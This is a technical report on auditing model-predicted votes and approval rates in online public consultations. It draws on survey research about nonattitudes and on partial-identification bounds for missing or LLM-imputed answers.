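# Auditing predictions of opinions that nobody has expressed

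## What is predicted, and why there is no recorded answer to compare it with

An online public consultation asks many people a policy question, lets them write proposals in their own words, and has them vote on one another's proposals. Governments, civic groups and researchers run these consultations on platforms such as Polis, Remesh and Make.org. Officials in Taiwan used Polis when regulating Uber, and researchers have used Remesh to draft guidelines for how AI assistants should answer medical questions. Participants write far more proposals than any one of them will read, so most people never vote on most proposals. Platforms increasingly use statistical models or language models to predict the missing votes, and similar models can produce answers for people who never took part. *Preference extrapolation* means using other information to predict a person's or group's response to a statement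 when they have no recorded response to it.

The organisation that runs the model and uses its output, the *operator*, may publish a claim such as "72% of the public approve of this rule". An *auditor*, an outside party that examines the predictions and reports on them, can't check this claim in the usual way, against people's answers, because the operator made the predictions for lack of answers. Once someone does answer, the prediction for that person is no longer needed, so the auditor has to find other evidence about predictions that are in use.

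### The vote matrix

The input is a table called the *vote matrix*, with one row per person and one column per *statement*. A statement is a short text that people approve, reject or rate. On Polis, an agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and a cell stays empty if the person never saw the statement (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*).

Most cells stay empty. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) lists the numbers of votes, people and statements in fourteen real consultations. Dividing these counts gives the last two columns below.

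| Consultation (platform) | People | Statements | Votes | Votes per person | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Europe (Make.org) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Healthcare, in French (Make.org) | 25,058 | 1,331 | 226,010 | 9 | 0.7% |
| US campus protests (Remesh) | 309 | 1,020 | 6,066 | 20 | 1.9% |
| Improving Bowling Green (Polis) | 2,031 | 896 | 226,136 | 111 | 12% |
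| Uber in Taiwan (Polis) | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | 26 | 13% |
| Taxation, in German (Make.org) | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 15 | 62% |

In all of these consultations except Bowling Green, the average person cast between 9 and 26 votes, whether there were 25 statements or 4,366. People have a roughly fixed amount of patience, so the more statements a consultation has, the larger the share of the matrix that is empty.

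The rest of this report uses a made-up consultation of typical size as its example. An operator recruits 1,000 volunteers to vote on 200 statements about how AI assistants should behave. Each volunteer votes on 20 statements, so the 20,000 votes fill 10% of a 200,000-cell matrix, and a typical statement has about 100 votes. The operator then drafts a new statement that nobody has seen: "An AI assistant should name its sources whenever it gives medical advice." A model predicts how people would respond, and the operator reports a predicted *approval rate* (the share of a defined group that approves a statement) of 72%. The operator makes this claim separately about the 1,000 volunteers and about the whole country.

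### Four kinds of empty cell

The example contains four kinds of empty cell, and they differ in what a model has to go on.

| | One of the 200 existing statements | The newly drafted statement |
|---|---|---|
| **One of the 1,000 volunteers** | 180,000 empty cells. The model has 20 votes by this person and about 100 votes on this statement by others. | 1,000 empty cells. The model has 20 votes by this person and none on the statement by anyone. |
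| **Anyone else in the country** | The model has no votes by this person and about 100 votes on the statement by volunteers. | The model has no votes by this person and none on the statement. |

Both of the operator's claims fall in the right-hand column. The claim about participants concerns 1,000 people who provided some evidence of their views. For the claim about the country, the operator must predict the opinions of millions who provided none, and about whom it has at most an age, a region and a level of education from census tables. That claim therefore needs an extra assumption about how the volunteers resemble everyone else.

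The filled cells are not a random sample of all cells, even in the top left corner, where the model has the most data. Small and colleagues explain that Polis picks the next statement to show semi-randomly, but gives extra weight to statements that are new, that attract agreement, or that help to place people on its map of opinion. People also decide when to stop voting. In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) point out that some subgroups then cast many more votes than others, which biases the tallies. They describe vote prediction as a possible remedy that carries serious risks.

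Some of the missing answers could still be collected. The operator could send the new statement to the 1,000 volunteers and commission a survey of the country. But Polis lets organisers invite people anonymously, so the operator may have no address to write to, and some members of the public refuse every survey or are too young or too ill to answer one. A new survey also cannot record what anyone thought on a past date. If the volunteers voted in March and the operator drafts the statement in June, the survey will show what they think in June, after three months of news about AI.

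Another obstacle is the number of missing answers. The consultation on the future of Europe left about 237 million cells empty. Any one of those answers could have been collected while the consultation ran, but not all of them, because at ten seconds a vote the average participant would have needed another twelve hours. This obstacle is milder than the others, because an auditor can still collect a random sample of the answers. Sampling doesn't help when nobody can reach the people, or when the prediction is about what people thought at a past date.

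### How current systems fill the cells

Polis uses the simplest method, filling each empty cell with the mean of the votes that the statement received. Suppose 100 volunteers saw one of the 200 statements, and 60 agreed, 25 disagreed and 15 passed. The mean is (60 − 25)/100 = 0.35, and Polis enters 0.35 for each of the other 900 volunteers. This value is a neutral filler that lets Polis compress the matrix into a two-dimensional map and then sort people into opinion groups. It is hardly a forecast of any one person's answer, since nobody can vote 0.35. The compression begins by subtracting each column's mean, so every filled-in cell becomes zero and people with few votes end up closer to the middle of the map. Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and multiplies the coordinates of the rest by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements the person voted on). For a volunteer with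 20 votes out of 200, the factor is about 3.2.

Polis counts only real votes in each group's tallies, but the filler helps determine who belongs to which group, and the groups determine which statements count as common ground. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), a paper by Polis's developers and the AI company Anthropic, the map and the groups are the basis for the syntheses of what participants said. A newly written statement has no column mean to use as filler, because its column is empty.

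Remesh predicts individual votes. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used it to develop guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each of the three runs drew on more than 1,500 people, around 5,000 written responses and nearly 100,000 votes. Remesh completes the matrix by what its developers call elicitation inference, which combines a language model with a latent factor model, a model that summarises each person and each statement by a short list of numbers learned from voting patterns. The method behind it, named STUMP, comes from Konya, Qiu and colleagues, in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (2022). In the version that Lequeu and colleagues tested, the predicted probability that person *i* approves statement *j* is

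$$\hat v_{ij} = \sigma(u_i \cdot W^{\top} e_j)$$

Here *e<sub>j</sub>* is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the statement's text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The matrix *W* shortens that list to the features that matter for voting in this consultation. The vector *u<sub>i</sub>* describes the person, and the function σ turns the product into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *W* and the vectors *u<sub>i</sub>* to reproduce the recorded votes as closely as possible. A new statement's embedding requires only its text, so the formula can give a number for each of the 1,000 volunteers before any of them has read the statement. It can't do this for a person who hasn't voted, because training learns each person's vector from their votes.

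In the work on AI assistants, the predicted votes determined which responses looked popular across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned those responses into 30 to 40 policy clauses, and the organisers chose 7 to 15 of them. Konya, Schirch and colleagues then asked a new group of people to vote on the final text, so the 75 to 81% support they report comes from recorded answers. The operator in the example skips this vote and publishes the prediction itself.

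A third approach describes each person to a language model in words instead of using the matrix formula. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted a process that writes new statements on behalf of groups of participants, which requires guessing who would like a statement before anyone has read it. They call this guess a *discriminative query*. Given person *i* and statement α, it returns *u<sub>i</sub>*(α), the rating this person would give. Their theory assumes the query always returns the true rating, but in practice they approximate it with one call to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tried this on a survey of 100 US residents about abortion. The prompt lists a participant's free-text answers, then their ratings of example statements and their reasons for those ratings, and finally the new statement with a request for the participant's most likely rating from 0 to 6.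 The model assigns a probability to each of the seven ratings, and the query returns the probability-weighted average. For example, if 4 and 5 each have a 50% chance, the query returns 4.5.

Pollsters have long had a method for estimating the opinions of people outside the consultation, called multilevel regression with poststratification. The analyst uses a survey to estimate how answers vary with traits such as age, region and education, then weights the estimate for each combination of traits by its share of the population. This requires recorded answers to the question from at least some people. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes an alternative that does not require them. The researchers give a language model a demographic profile and read off probabilities for each vote choice, without fitting a model to known outcomes. An operator who wants to predict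 a whole country's opinion of a statement nobody has voted on yet has to do something similar, or first predict the volunteers' votes and then treat those predictions as survey data.

The accuracy of these systems is a separate question. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues listed a way to calculate the margin of error for totals that include predicted votes as something that still needed to be invented.

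### The target answer

A prediction's error is its difference from the *target answer*, which is the answer a person would give if asked this question, in this wording, at this time. For the operator's first claim, the target answer is how each volunteer would vote if the sentence about medical sources appeared on the screen now, with the platform's usual buttons below it.

This target is modest because it leaves out what the volunteers would think after a weekend of expert briefings, and which rule would serve them best. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that simulating the votes of a better-informed public is perhaps riskier than simulating the votes of people as they are. But even the modest definition assumes that each person already has an answer. Lequeu and colleagues build this assumption into their mathematics. They posit a complete matrix behind the partly filled one, with +1 or −1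 in every cell, and they discard neutral votes in order to compare platforms. The assumption is convenient in a formula, but it is an empirical claim about people, and survey researchers have been testing claims like it since the 1950s.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. One third of respondents took a firm position anyway, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item. HuffPost, which later repeated the experiment with the polling firm YouGov, puts the figure at 20 to 40% across Bishop's series of surveys on fictitious or unknown laws.

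The share of respondents who gave an opinion on the act depended heavily on how the interviewer asked. In one experiment it was 24%, but only 4% when interviewers also offered the reply that one had not thought much about the issue. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) followed this up in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* with a split-ballot experiment, in which different respondents get different versions of a question, and a replication, using three invented issues. They concluded that people answer largely because the form of the question and the interviewer's handling of "don't know" pressure them to.

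The HuffPost/YouGov survey ran online and showed "unsure" as an option. Of 334 respondents, 85% chose it, 9% wanted the imaginary law repealed and 6% did not. Two further samples of more than 600 people each read a version with a political cue. When the question attributed the call for repeal to President Obama, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed with it. When the question attributed it to the Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Nobody can have had a view of the act beforehand, so a few words of attribution were enough to produce a partisan divide.

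Sturgis and Smith (2010, *Fictitious issues revisited*) told British respondents that Parliament was considering a "Monetary Control Bill" and asked for their position on a five-point scale. A significant minority supported or opposed it. People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to do so, while people who knew more about politics were less likely. Sturgis and Smith argue that respondents work out what the bill is probably about and then answer based on their party loyalties and the debates of the day, rather than at random.

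That account matters for preference extrapolation because answers built this way are predictable. A model that knew each respondent's party would have predicted the answers well on the version that named Obama. So accurate predictions of people's answers are no evidence that they held those opinions before somebody asked. Readers can understand and judge the operator's sentence about medical sources, which they can't do with an invented law. As with an invented law, though, no volunteer has seen the sentence before, and at least some will make up their minds while reading it.

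### Answers that change

The other test is to ask the same people again. The political scientist Philip Converse used a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the findings and the long dispute about them. Answers to the same policy question two years apart correlated at only .3 to .5, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position and 0 that the earlier answer did not help predict the later one. If opinion on a yes-or-no question were evenly divided, correlations of that size would mean that 25 to 35% of people switched sides.

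Converse did not think that the people who switched answers had changed their minds. The totals for and against barely moved, so real changes of mind would have had to cancel almost exactly. Answers four years apart also typically correlated as strongly as answers two years apart, whereas real change should accumulate. He proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a fixed view and the others have none and pick an answer at random. Under this model, everyone who switched between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The fit was almost perfect on a question about power and housing, and close on the other questions.

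Several researchers reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions. John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued that people have stable attitudes and that only their responses vary around them. Christopher Achen attributed most of the error to the survey instrument, and Robert Erikson concluded that the evidence ruled out the black-and-white model in its literal form. Smith thinks both camps separated attitudes from non-attitudes too sharply, and that the difference is one of degree. But vague wording can't be the full explanation. In one study he cites, between 14 and 47% of the people who could not define a term used in a question still gave an opinion on that question.

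These interviews are old and concern the major issues of their day, so their percentages don't carry over to a vote on AI assistants. A more useful result is that answers were about as unstable over two years as over four. If instability doesn't grow with the interval, much of it probably appears when people are asked again after a few weeks.

### What "right" and "wrong" can mean

If Converse's model is right and the correlation is .4, 400 of the 1,000 volunteers have a fixed view of the new statement and the other 600 answer at random. A predictive model that got every fixed view right would match all of the 400 and about half of the 600, or 70% of the votes. No improvement to the model could raise that figure. The volunteers' own earlier answers would predict their votes no better, since 30% of volunteers would give a different answer the next time. Clearer statements would raise the limit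 if Achen is right that the questions are at fault, but not if Converse is right.

For someone in between, the target answer is best understood as a probability, for example that this volunteer would approve six times out of ten. A model may also output 0.6 when the person has a firm answer but the model cannot determine which one. One recorded vote cannot distinguish the two cases, so a single mismatch is weak evidence against the model.

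Approval rates are more stable than individual answers. The 600 coin tosses would usually yield within a dozen or so of 300 approvals, so the rate among 1,000 people would vary by about one percentage point from one occasion to the next. The operator's 72% can therefore be meaningful and testable even if many of the individual answers behind it are not.

However, averaging does not remove influences that push many people's answers in the same direction, such as the form of the question. Smith reports that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 points. Suppose 20% of the public would choose that option for the medical-sources statement and the rest would split 72 to 28. The same survey would then show 72% approval among people with an opinion and 58% among the whole public. No particular survey result would show the 72% to be wrong until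 the operator has fixed the wording, the response options, the date and the group that the percentage refers to.

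## What the collected answers can and cannot settle: the mathematics of missing opinions

Once the operator has fixed the wording, response options, date and group, an approval rate is a definite number, and the votes in the matrix limit what it can be. One of the 200 existing statements in the example received votes from 100 of the 1,000 volunteers, and 70 of those approved. The other 900 never saw it.

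### Bounds that assume nothing about the silent volunteers

If none of the 900 would approve, approval among the volunteers is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. If all of them would, it is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. These two figures are *bounds*, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The only assumption so far is that the 100 recorded votes match the target answers.

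The general formula splits a population into people whose answers are on record (*z* = 1) and people whose answers are missing (*z* = 0). With *y* = 1 for a person who would approve,

$$P(y=1) = P(y=1\mid z=1)\,P(z=1) + P(y=1\mid z=0)\,P(z=0)$$

The matrix gives approval among voters (0.7) and the shares of voters (0.1) and non-voters (0.9), but not approval among non-voters, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The width of the interval for overall approval therefore always equals the share of missing answers, here 90 percentage points. The economist Charles Manski proposed this analysis in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends it as a starting point for research with missing data because it yields the most credible conclusions.

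For the newly drafted statement about medical sources, every answer is missing, so the bounds are 0% and 100%. Running a model changes neither interval, because its predictions are one way of filling the empty cells and the bounds already allow for every way. *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) raises this objection to imputation, the common practice of filling gaps in a dataset with plausible values and then analysing the completed table. The results are useful only if the assumed distribution of the missing values is close to correct, and the paper argues that such assumptions usually lack a credible basis.

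A survey of the whole country has the same problem if some people refuse to take part. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) proposes that pollsters report

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{P(z=1)^2/N + P(z=0)^2}$$

where *N* is the number of respondents. The formula applies to an estimate placed in the middle of the bounds, and it combines the largest possible sampling variance with the largest possible bias from refusals. If 60% of the people contacted reply and 1,000 replies come in, the result is 20 percentage points. The usual formula for sampling error alone gives 1.6. A million replies would still leave the 20 points, because more answers from people who reply carry no information about people who don't.

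Hardly anyone would believe that only 7% approve of the existing statement when 70 of the 100 voters were in favour. The bounds are useful because they separate what is known from the votes from what an operator assumes. If an operator reports a range narrower than 7% to 97%, it depends on an assumption, and an auditor can ask what that assumption is and whether any data could refute it.

### What each assumption buys

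The table applies several assumptions to the existing statement with 70 approvals among 100 votes.

| Assumption about the 900 silent volunteers | Approval among the 1,000 | Could the votes already collected refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–97% | There is nothing to refute |
| They are no more favourable than the voters | 7–70% | No |
| Their approval rate is within 15 points of the voters' rate | 56.5–83.5% | No |
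| They approve at the same rate as the voters | 70% | No |
| Within each opinion group, they approve at the same rate as the voters | 60% | No |
| A model's predictions are right equally often for them and for the voters | 61% | In extreme cases |

Statisticians call the assumption behind the 70% *missing at random*. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, it yields a single number but may make the result much less credible. There are particular reasons to doubt the assumption in online consultations. In the Polis data that *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) analyses, often up to a third of voters respond to only one statement, frequently their own, while a few vote on hundreds. Most votes on a typical statement therefore come from unusually persistent voters. The paper finds that a small set of statements could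 cover nearly everyone's views in practice, but this finding assumes that the partial ballots are representative.

The 60% in the table comes from a milder version of the assumption. Suppose 400 volunteers belong to opinion group A and 600 to group B. Of the 100 voters, 70 came from A, and 56 of them approved (80%). The other 30 came from B, and 14 approved (47%). Applying each group's rate to its silent members gives 600 approvals among 1,000. Matrix models work roughly this way, but they use each person's whole voting record instead of two groups. The same 100 votes support 70% or 60%, depending on which version of the assumption one accepts. The smaller group cast most of the votes, which shows that chance alone did not determine who voted on this statement. But only answers from silent people could show that they would approve at some rate other than 70%.

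A platform can make the assumption true by design. If it randomly chooses who sees a statement, and everyone who sees it votes, voters and non-voters differ only by chance. Polis does not work this way, but an operator could set aside some of each volunteer's 20 votes for randomly drawn statements.

An assumption about the direction of bias is often easier to defend than an exact rate. Polis shows agreeable statements more often, and people who dislike a consultation may leave early, so voters are plausibly more favourable than the silent. This assumption rules out support above 70% but still allows support as low as 7%, so an operator who wants to claim majority support also needs a limit on how far support among the silent can fall below support among voters. The table's limit of 15 points is a guess. The assumed direction may also be wrong for a particular statement, for instance if its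 opponents are the most eager to vote on it.

A model's predictions can also narrow the bounds, even if some are wrong, as long as the operator knows the error rates. Suppose the operator tests a model on the 100 voters, without having trained it on their votes on this statement. The model predicts approval for 56 of the 70 who approved (80%) and for 9 of the 30 who did not (30%). It then predicts approval for 540 of the 900 silent volunteers (60%). If the 80% and 30% rates also hold for the silent volunteers, their true approval rate *s* must satisfy 0.8*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.6, so *s* is 60%, and approval among all 1,000 is 61%. Some results would be inconsistent with this assumption. If the model had predicted approval for 810 of the 900 (90%), no value of *s* would fit, because the model should predict approval for only about 80% of them even if they all approved.

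A measurement used like this is called a shadow variable. It is related to the answer, but among people with the same answer, it is unrelated to whether they gave it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) develops a version of this method for inaccurate measurements by language models. The method produces an interval instead of a single number. In a partly artificial test on customer-service data, the measurements made the intervals about 89% narrower on average. This gain depends on having some real answers to the question being studied.

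The new statement has no answers, so the operator has to borrow from other statements. One of the 200 might read "An AI assistant should say where its information comes from". If the 70% is right for this statement, and approval of the new one is within five points of it, then approval of the new one lies between 65% and 75%. Without the 70%, the similarity assumption gives a range of 2% to 100%, which rules out almost nothing. An auditor can test the assumption on pairs of existing statements with similar texts, and a similar pair 20 points apart would refute it as a general rule. Applying a successful test to the new statement requires assuming that it resembles the pairs already checked. That may not hold, since a few words naming a politician were enough to split respondents by party over the invented laws in the previous section.

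Claims about combinations of opinions are even weaker. If 70% approve one statement and 60% another, the share who approve both can be anything from 30% to 60%. In the example, only about ten of the 1,000 volunteers would have voted on any given pair, so the matrix gives little information about the overlap. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) sets out which conclusions different kinds of human data support, including the case where the totals are known but not the overlap. When the target population has given no answers, the paper's table lists only the model's own proposed distribution, and the missing frequencies depend on the model.

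### Asking more models

An operator without human answers may try to compensate for their absence by collecting more predictions, from several models and with several wordings of the prompt. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) works out what can be inferred from such predictions about a share that nobody has observed. The paper applies this to labelling texts, for instance as toxic or harmless, but the same mathematics applies if each item is a volunteer and the hidden label is whether that volunteer would approve.

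They distinguish three designs. An analyst may ask one model the same question several times, ask several named models once each, or ask several named models several times each. In every design, let *u* stand for the pattern of responses about one volunteer, θ for the true approval rate, and *q*<sub>1</sub>(*u*) and *q*<sub>0</sub>(*u*) for how often the pattern occurs among people who would and would not approve. The analyst observes only how often each pattern occurs overall:

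$$p(u) = (1-\theta)\,q_0(u) + \theta\,q_1(u)$$

The responses alone leave the true share θ completely open, because *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> may be equal. Suppose three models all predict approval for the same 720 volunteers and rejection for the other 280. If the models are perfect, approval is 72%. But their predictions may depend on something unrelated to this opinion, such as how politely each volunteer writes. If true approval is 30%, the models would then predict approval for 72% of the 300 supporters (216) and 72% of the 700 others (504), which again makes 720. The same construction works for every θ from 0 to 100%.

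It doesn't help to assume that supporters receive at least as many approval predictions from the models as everyone else, because the two groups could still receive equal numbers. A larger panel doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues show that if a method always reports an interval, and that interval is guaranteed to contain the true share 95% of the time whatever the models' errors, the method must report "0 to 100%" at least 90% of the time. They also reject the usual assumption that the models' errors are independent, because language models share training data and may make the same mistakes.

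The bounds narrow once the analyst knows something about accuracy from outside the panel. Suppose the model predicts approval for at least a share *a* of the people who would approve, and rejection for at least a share *b* of those who would not. Let *w* be the share of all volunteers for whom it predicts approval. The correctly spotted supporters can't outnumber all approval predictions, so *a*θ ≤ *w*. The approval predictions come from at most all supporters plus a share 1 − *b* of the others, so *w* ≤ θ + (1 − *b*)(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

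$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. For the operator's 72%, accuracy of at least 90% among supporters and 80% among the others puts the true rate between 65% and 80%. With 80% and 70%, the range is 60 to 90%.

The analyst can also calibrate a particular pattern of predictions instead of a whole model. If all models predict approval for 500 of the 1,000 volunteers, and at least 95% of these unanimous predictions are correct, then at least 47.5% of the volunteers approve, whatever the other 500 think.

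Restrictions of this kind are more useful to an auditor than untestable assumptions because data can show them to be false. Suppose two models are each claimed to be at least 90% accurate in both directions, and one predicts approval for 72% of the volunteers, the other for 50%. The first result implies a true approval rate between 69% and 80%, the second between 44% and 56%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the accuracy claims is wrong.

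Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,000 texts labelled by experts, who judged 65% toxic. The panel consisted of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all long superseded. With accuracies measured on the same texts, GPT-4 alone gave bounds of 49.7% and 70.7%, and adding the two weaker models did not narrow them. Allowing for uncertainty in the accuracies widened the bounds to 46.8% and 74.4%. Storing only the number of positive responses per text, without recording which model gave them, widened the original 49.7–70.7% interval to 34.8–73.1%. An auditor should ask the operator to keep each model's individual responses.

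More accurate models would give tighter bounds. If a model were right about at least 95% of the people who agree and at least 95% of those who disagree, a predicted agreement rate of 72% would mean a true rate between about 70.5% and 76%. But accuracy has to be measured against real answers, and because nobody has responded to the new statement, those can only be answers to other questions.

### People without a settled answer

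All the bounds so far assume that each volunteer has an answer, recorded or not. The evidence on people who make up their minds while reading a question suggests that some have none. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose bounds for a similar problem in political science, where researchers sort texts into categories and some texts fit more than one. They mark an ambiguous case with *A<sub>i</sub>* = 1 and a clear one with *A<sub>i</sub>* = 0, write *Ŷ<sub>i</sub>* for the label a person or model gave, and count every ambiguous case first as a no and then as a yes:

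$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[(1-A_i)\hat Y_i + A_i\right]$$

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 volunteers have no settled view of the new statement, and 576 of the other 800 (72%) approve. If the clear cases are labeled correctly, approval among all 1,000 would be between 57.6%, if none of the 200 came to approve, and 77.6%, if all of them did. Collecting more answers would not narrow this range, because the 200 missing answers do not yet exist.

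Checking everyone for ambiguity would take a lot of work, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a rough signal and correct it with a random sample. Suppose models disagree about 150 of the 1,000 volunteers. A reviewer examines 100 people at random and finds 20 without a settled view, whereas the models had flagged 15 in that sample. The flags undercounted by 5 in a tenth of the population, so the estimate rises by 50, from 150 to 200. Treating a settled person as unsettled only makes the interval wider than necessary, while missing an unsettled one can make it too narrow. They therefore advise marking a case as ambiguous whenever there is a defensible alternative.

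The signal worked reasonably well for texts. The researchers had 13 language models and three doctoral students label samples from 14 published studies. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, average disagreement between models, on a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (an even split), was 0.075 where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they were divided. The signal may not work as well for opinions, because anyone can reread an ambiguous text, but a volunteer's lack of a settled view may not show in the information the models receive. An operator using these bounds would need another way to identify people without settled views, such as asking a sample of volunteers the same question twice.

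### The case for treating a model as an estimator

A more optimistic view is that a language model has, in effect, already collected people's answers, because its training text contains so many of them. Yang (2026) turns this view into a theorem in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The theorem covers average answers, not individual ones. For yes-or-no answers, the average is the approval rate, which is what the operator publishes.

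Write μ<sub>k</sub> for the true average answer to question *k*, *v<sub>k</sub>* for the variance of people's answers around it, and *p<sub>k</sub>* for the question's weight. As the training data grow, the model's estimate approaches μ<sub>k</sub> + ε<sub>k</sub>, where ε<sub>k</sub> is a bias that remains because no model in the family can represent the true distribution exactly. The expected squared error in predicting a person's answer approaches

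$$\sum_k p_k v_k + \sum_k p_k \varepsilon_k^2$$

The first sum is unavoidable because people differ. If the bias is zero, the model does as well as any possible predictor, including one built from a survey. Statisticians have long known the parts of this argument. It shows that, contrary to a common complaint, a model can get an average right without imitating individual people.

A large bias can add little to the squared error, though. Suppose the model estimates 72% approval and the true rate is 60%. The unavoidable part of the error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the bias adds 0.12² = 0.0144. The squared error is only 6% above the best possible, but the published approval rate is wrong by 12 points.

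An auditor would also need to know whether the conditions of the theorem hold.

| Condition | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| The answers have fixed limits and the number of questions is finite | Yes, from the questionnaire |
| The training data are a representative sample of the target population's answers | Only with access to the training data and a reliable survey to compare them with |
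| The question occurs in the training data | Only with access to the training data; a newly drafted statement fails if this means its exact wording |
| Training has come close to the best model in the family | Not directly |
| The remaining bias is small enough for the purpose | Yes, with new human answers |

Yang calls representative training data the most demanding requirement and the one most likely to fail in practice, because text from the web overrepresents some groups. If the training population differs from the country, the model's estimate approaches the average of the training population, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. The paper gives a formula that limits the bias, but it depends on the divergence between the true distribution of answers and the closest one the model family can represent, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true distribution. A divergence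 of only 0.01 would allow a bias of 28 points on a yes-or-no question.

The most important condition for the new statement is that the question occurs in the training data. The central consistency proof takes the model's estimate to be the average of the human answers to that question in the training data, and lets the number of those answers grow without limit, but a sentence drafted in June has no such answers. People have long argued online about whether chatbots should cite their sources, which is a fair reason to expect a decent prediction even though the sentence is new. That reasoning again relies on the similarity assumption, however, and the theorem sets no threshold for how much similarity is enough. Yang excludes experiments with no counterpart in the training data, as well as policy decisions that put lives at stake.

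The paper also offers a calibration procedure for practical use. The researcher collects at least 500 human answers paired with the model's, including at least 50 for each condition of the study, and stops using the model if its bias is as large as the effect of interest. This is sound advice, but 500 answers to the new statement from a random sample of the volunteers would alone be enough to estimate its approval rate to within about four percentage points, so the procedure saves money only if the bias measured on some questions carries over to others.

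### How much error a decision can absorb

An operator usually wants an approval rate in order to decide something, and the decision can be right even when the rate is wrong. Suppose the operator adopts a rule if more than half of the 1,000 volunteers approve. The existing statement has 70 recorded approvals, so it needs 431 more from the 900 silent volunteers, or just under 48% of them. Since 70% of the voters approved, the statement still gets a majority if approval among the silent volunteers is no more than 22 points lower. The votes can't prove that it is, but people who disagree about the exact rate may agree that the gap is no larger than that.

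The model predicts 720 approvals for the new statement. If false approvals outnumber missed approvals by 220 or more, there are at most 500 true approvals and the decision changes. The share of correct individual predictions is a poor guide to whether this has happened. A model could be right about 78% of the volunteers and still cause the wrong decision, if all 220 of its errors are false approvals. Another could be right about only 44% and give the right total, if 280 false approvals cancel 280 missed ones. An auditor of a majority decision should therefore look for errors that are mostly in one direction.

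Smaller errors can change a ranking. Suppose the operator adopts the more popular of two drafts, and the predictions are 72% and 68%. If each prediction is off by three points, the true rates could be 69% and 71%, which would reverse the order. The operator can rely on the order only if the gap is more than twice the largest possible error, or if there is reason to believe that both predictions err in the same direction by a similar amount.

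Many consultations produce a short list of statements that should represent everyone. One requirement in social choice, the theory of collective decisions, is that no large group with a shared view is left without a statement it approves. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) is about whether a chosen list meets such a requirement "possibly" (for some way of filling in the missing votes) or "necessarily" (for every way). It gives efficient procedures for deciding this for one type of incomplete ballot. "Necessarily" corresponds to Manski's bounds and is about as hard to achieve. If the operator picks 10 of the 200 statements, about 340 volunteers will have voted on none of them, assuming the platform showed all statements equally often. Those 340 might all reject the list and share a favourite outside it.

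One way to deal with missing votes is to collect them where they matter most. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) prove that methods which do not adapt to earlier votes need an impractical amount of information. Their algorithm shows newcomers the statements that look promising from previous votes. It guarantees common forms of fair representation even when each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements. Because the guarantee depends on real votes, it can't cover a statement that nobody has seen.

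Predictions are needed again when a language model also writes the statements. In a 2025 follow-up to *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Niclas Boehmer and colleagues drop the assumption that the model always predicts a person's rating correctly. Their process builds a list of statements within a total word limit, and each statement represents a number of people in proportion to its length. With 1,000 volunteers and a limit of 100 words, a ten-word statement represents 100 people. If the model answers every query exactly, no group of 100 volunteers can justifiably complain that they would all rate some other ten-word statement 6 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7, while each rates their assigned statement below 6.

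If each predicted rating can be wrong by up to β points, the guarantee weakens by 2β because, as in the ranking of two drafts, the model may underrate the preferred statement and overrate the assigned one. With β = 1, the guarantee excludes only complaints from groups whose members all rate their assigned statement below 4. Errors in writing statements weaken it further. If the model's best attempt wins only a share γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would win, misjudges length by a factor μ, and loses up to δ rating points, the full guarantee allows a shortfall of 2β + δ points and covers only groups 1/(γμ) times as large. With γ = 0.5 and no error in length, it no longer covers a group of 100 but still covers a group of 200. Fish and colleagues also prove that no other process with the same queries can guarantee a smaller shortfall than 2β + δ. In simulations with 60 artificial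 participants and random errors, the lists did much better than the worst case.

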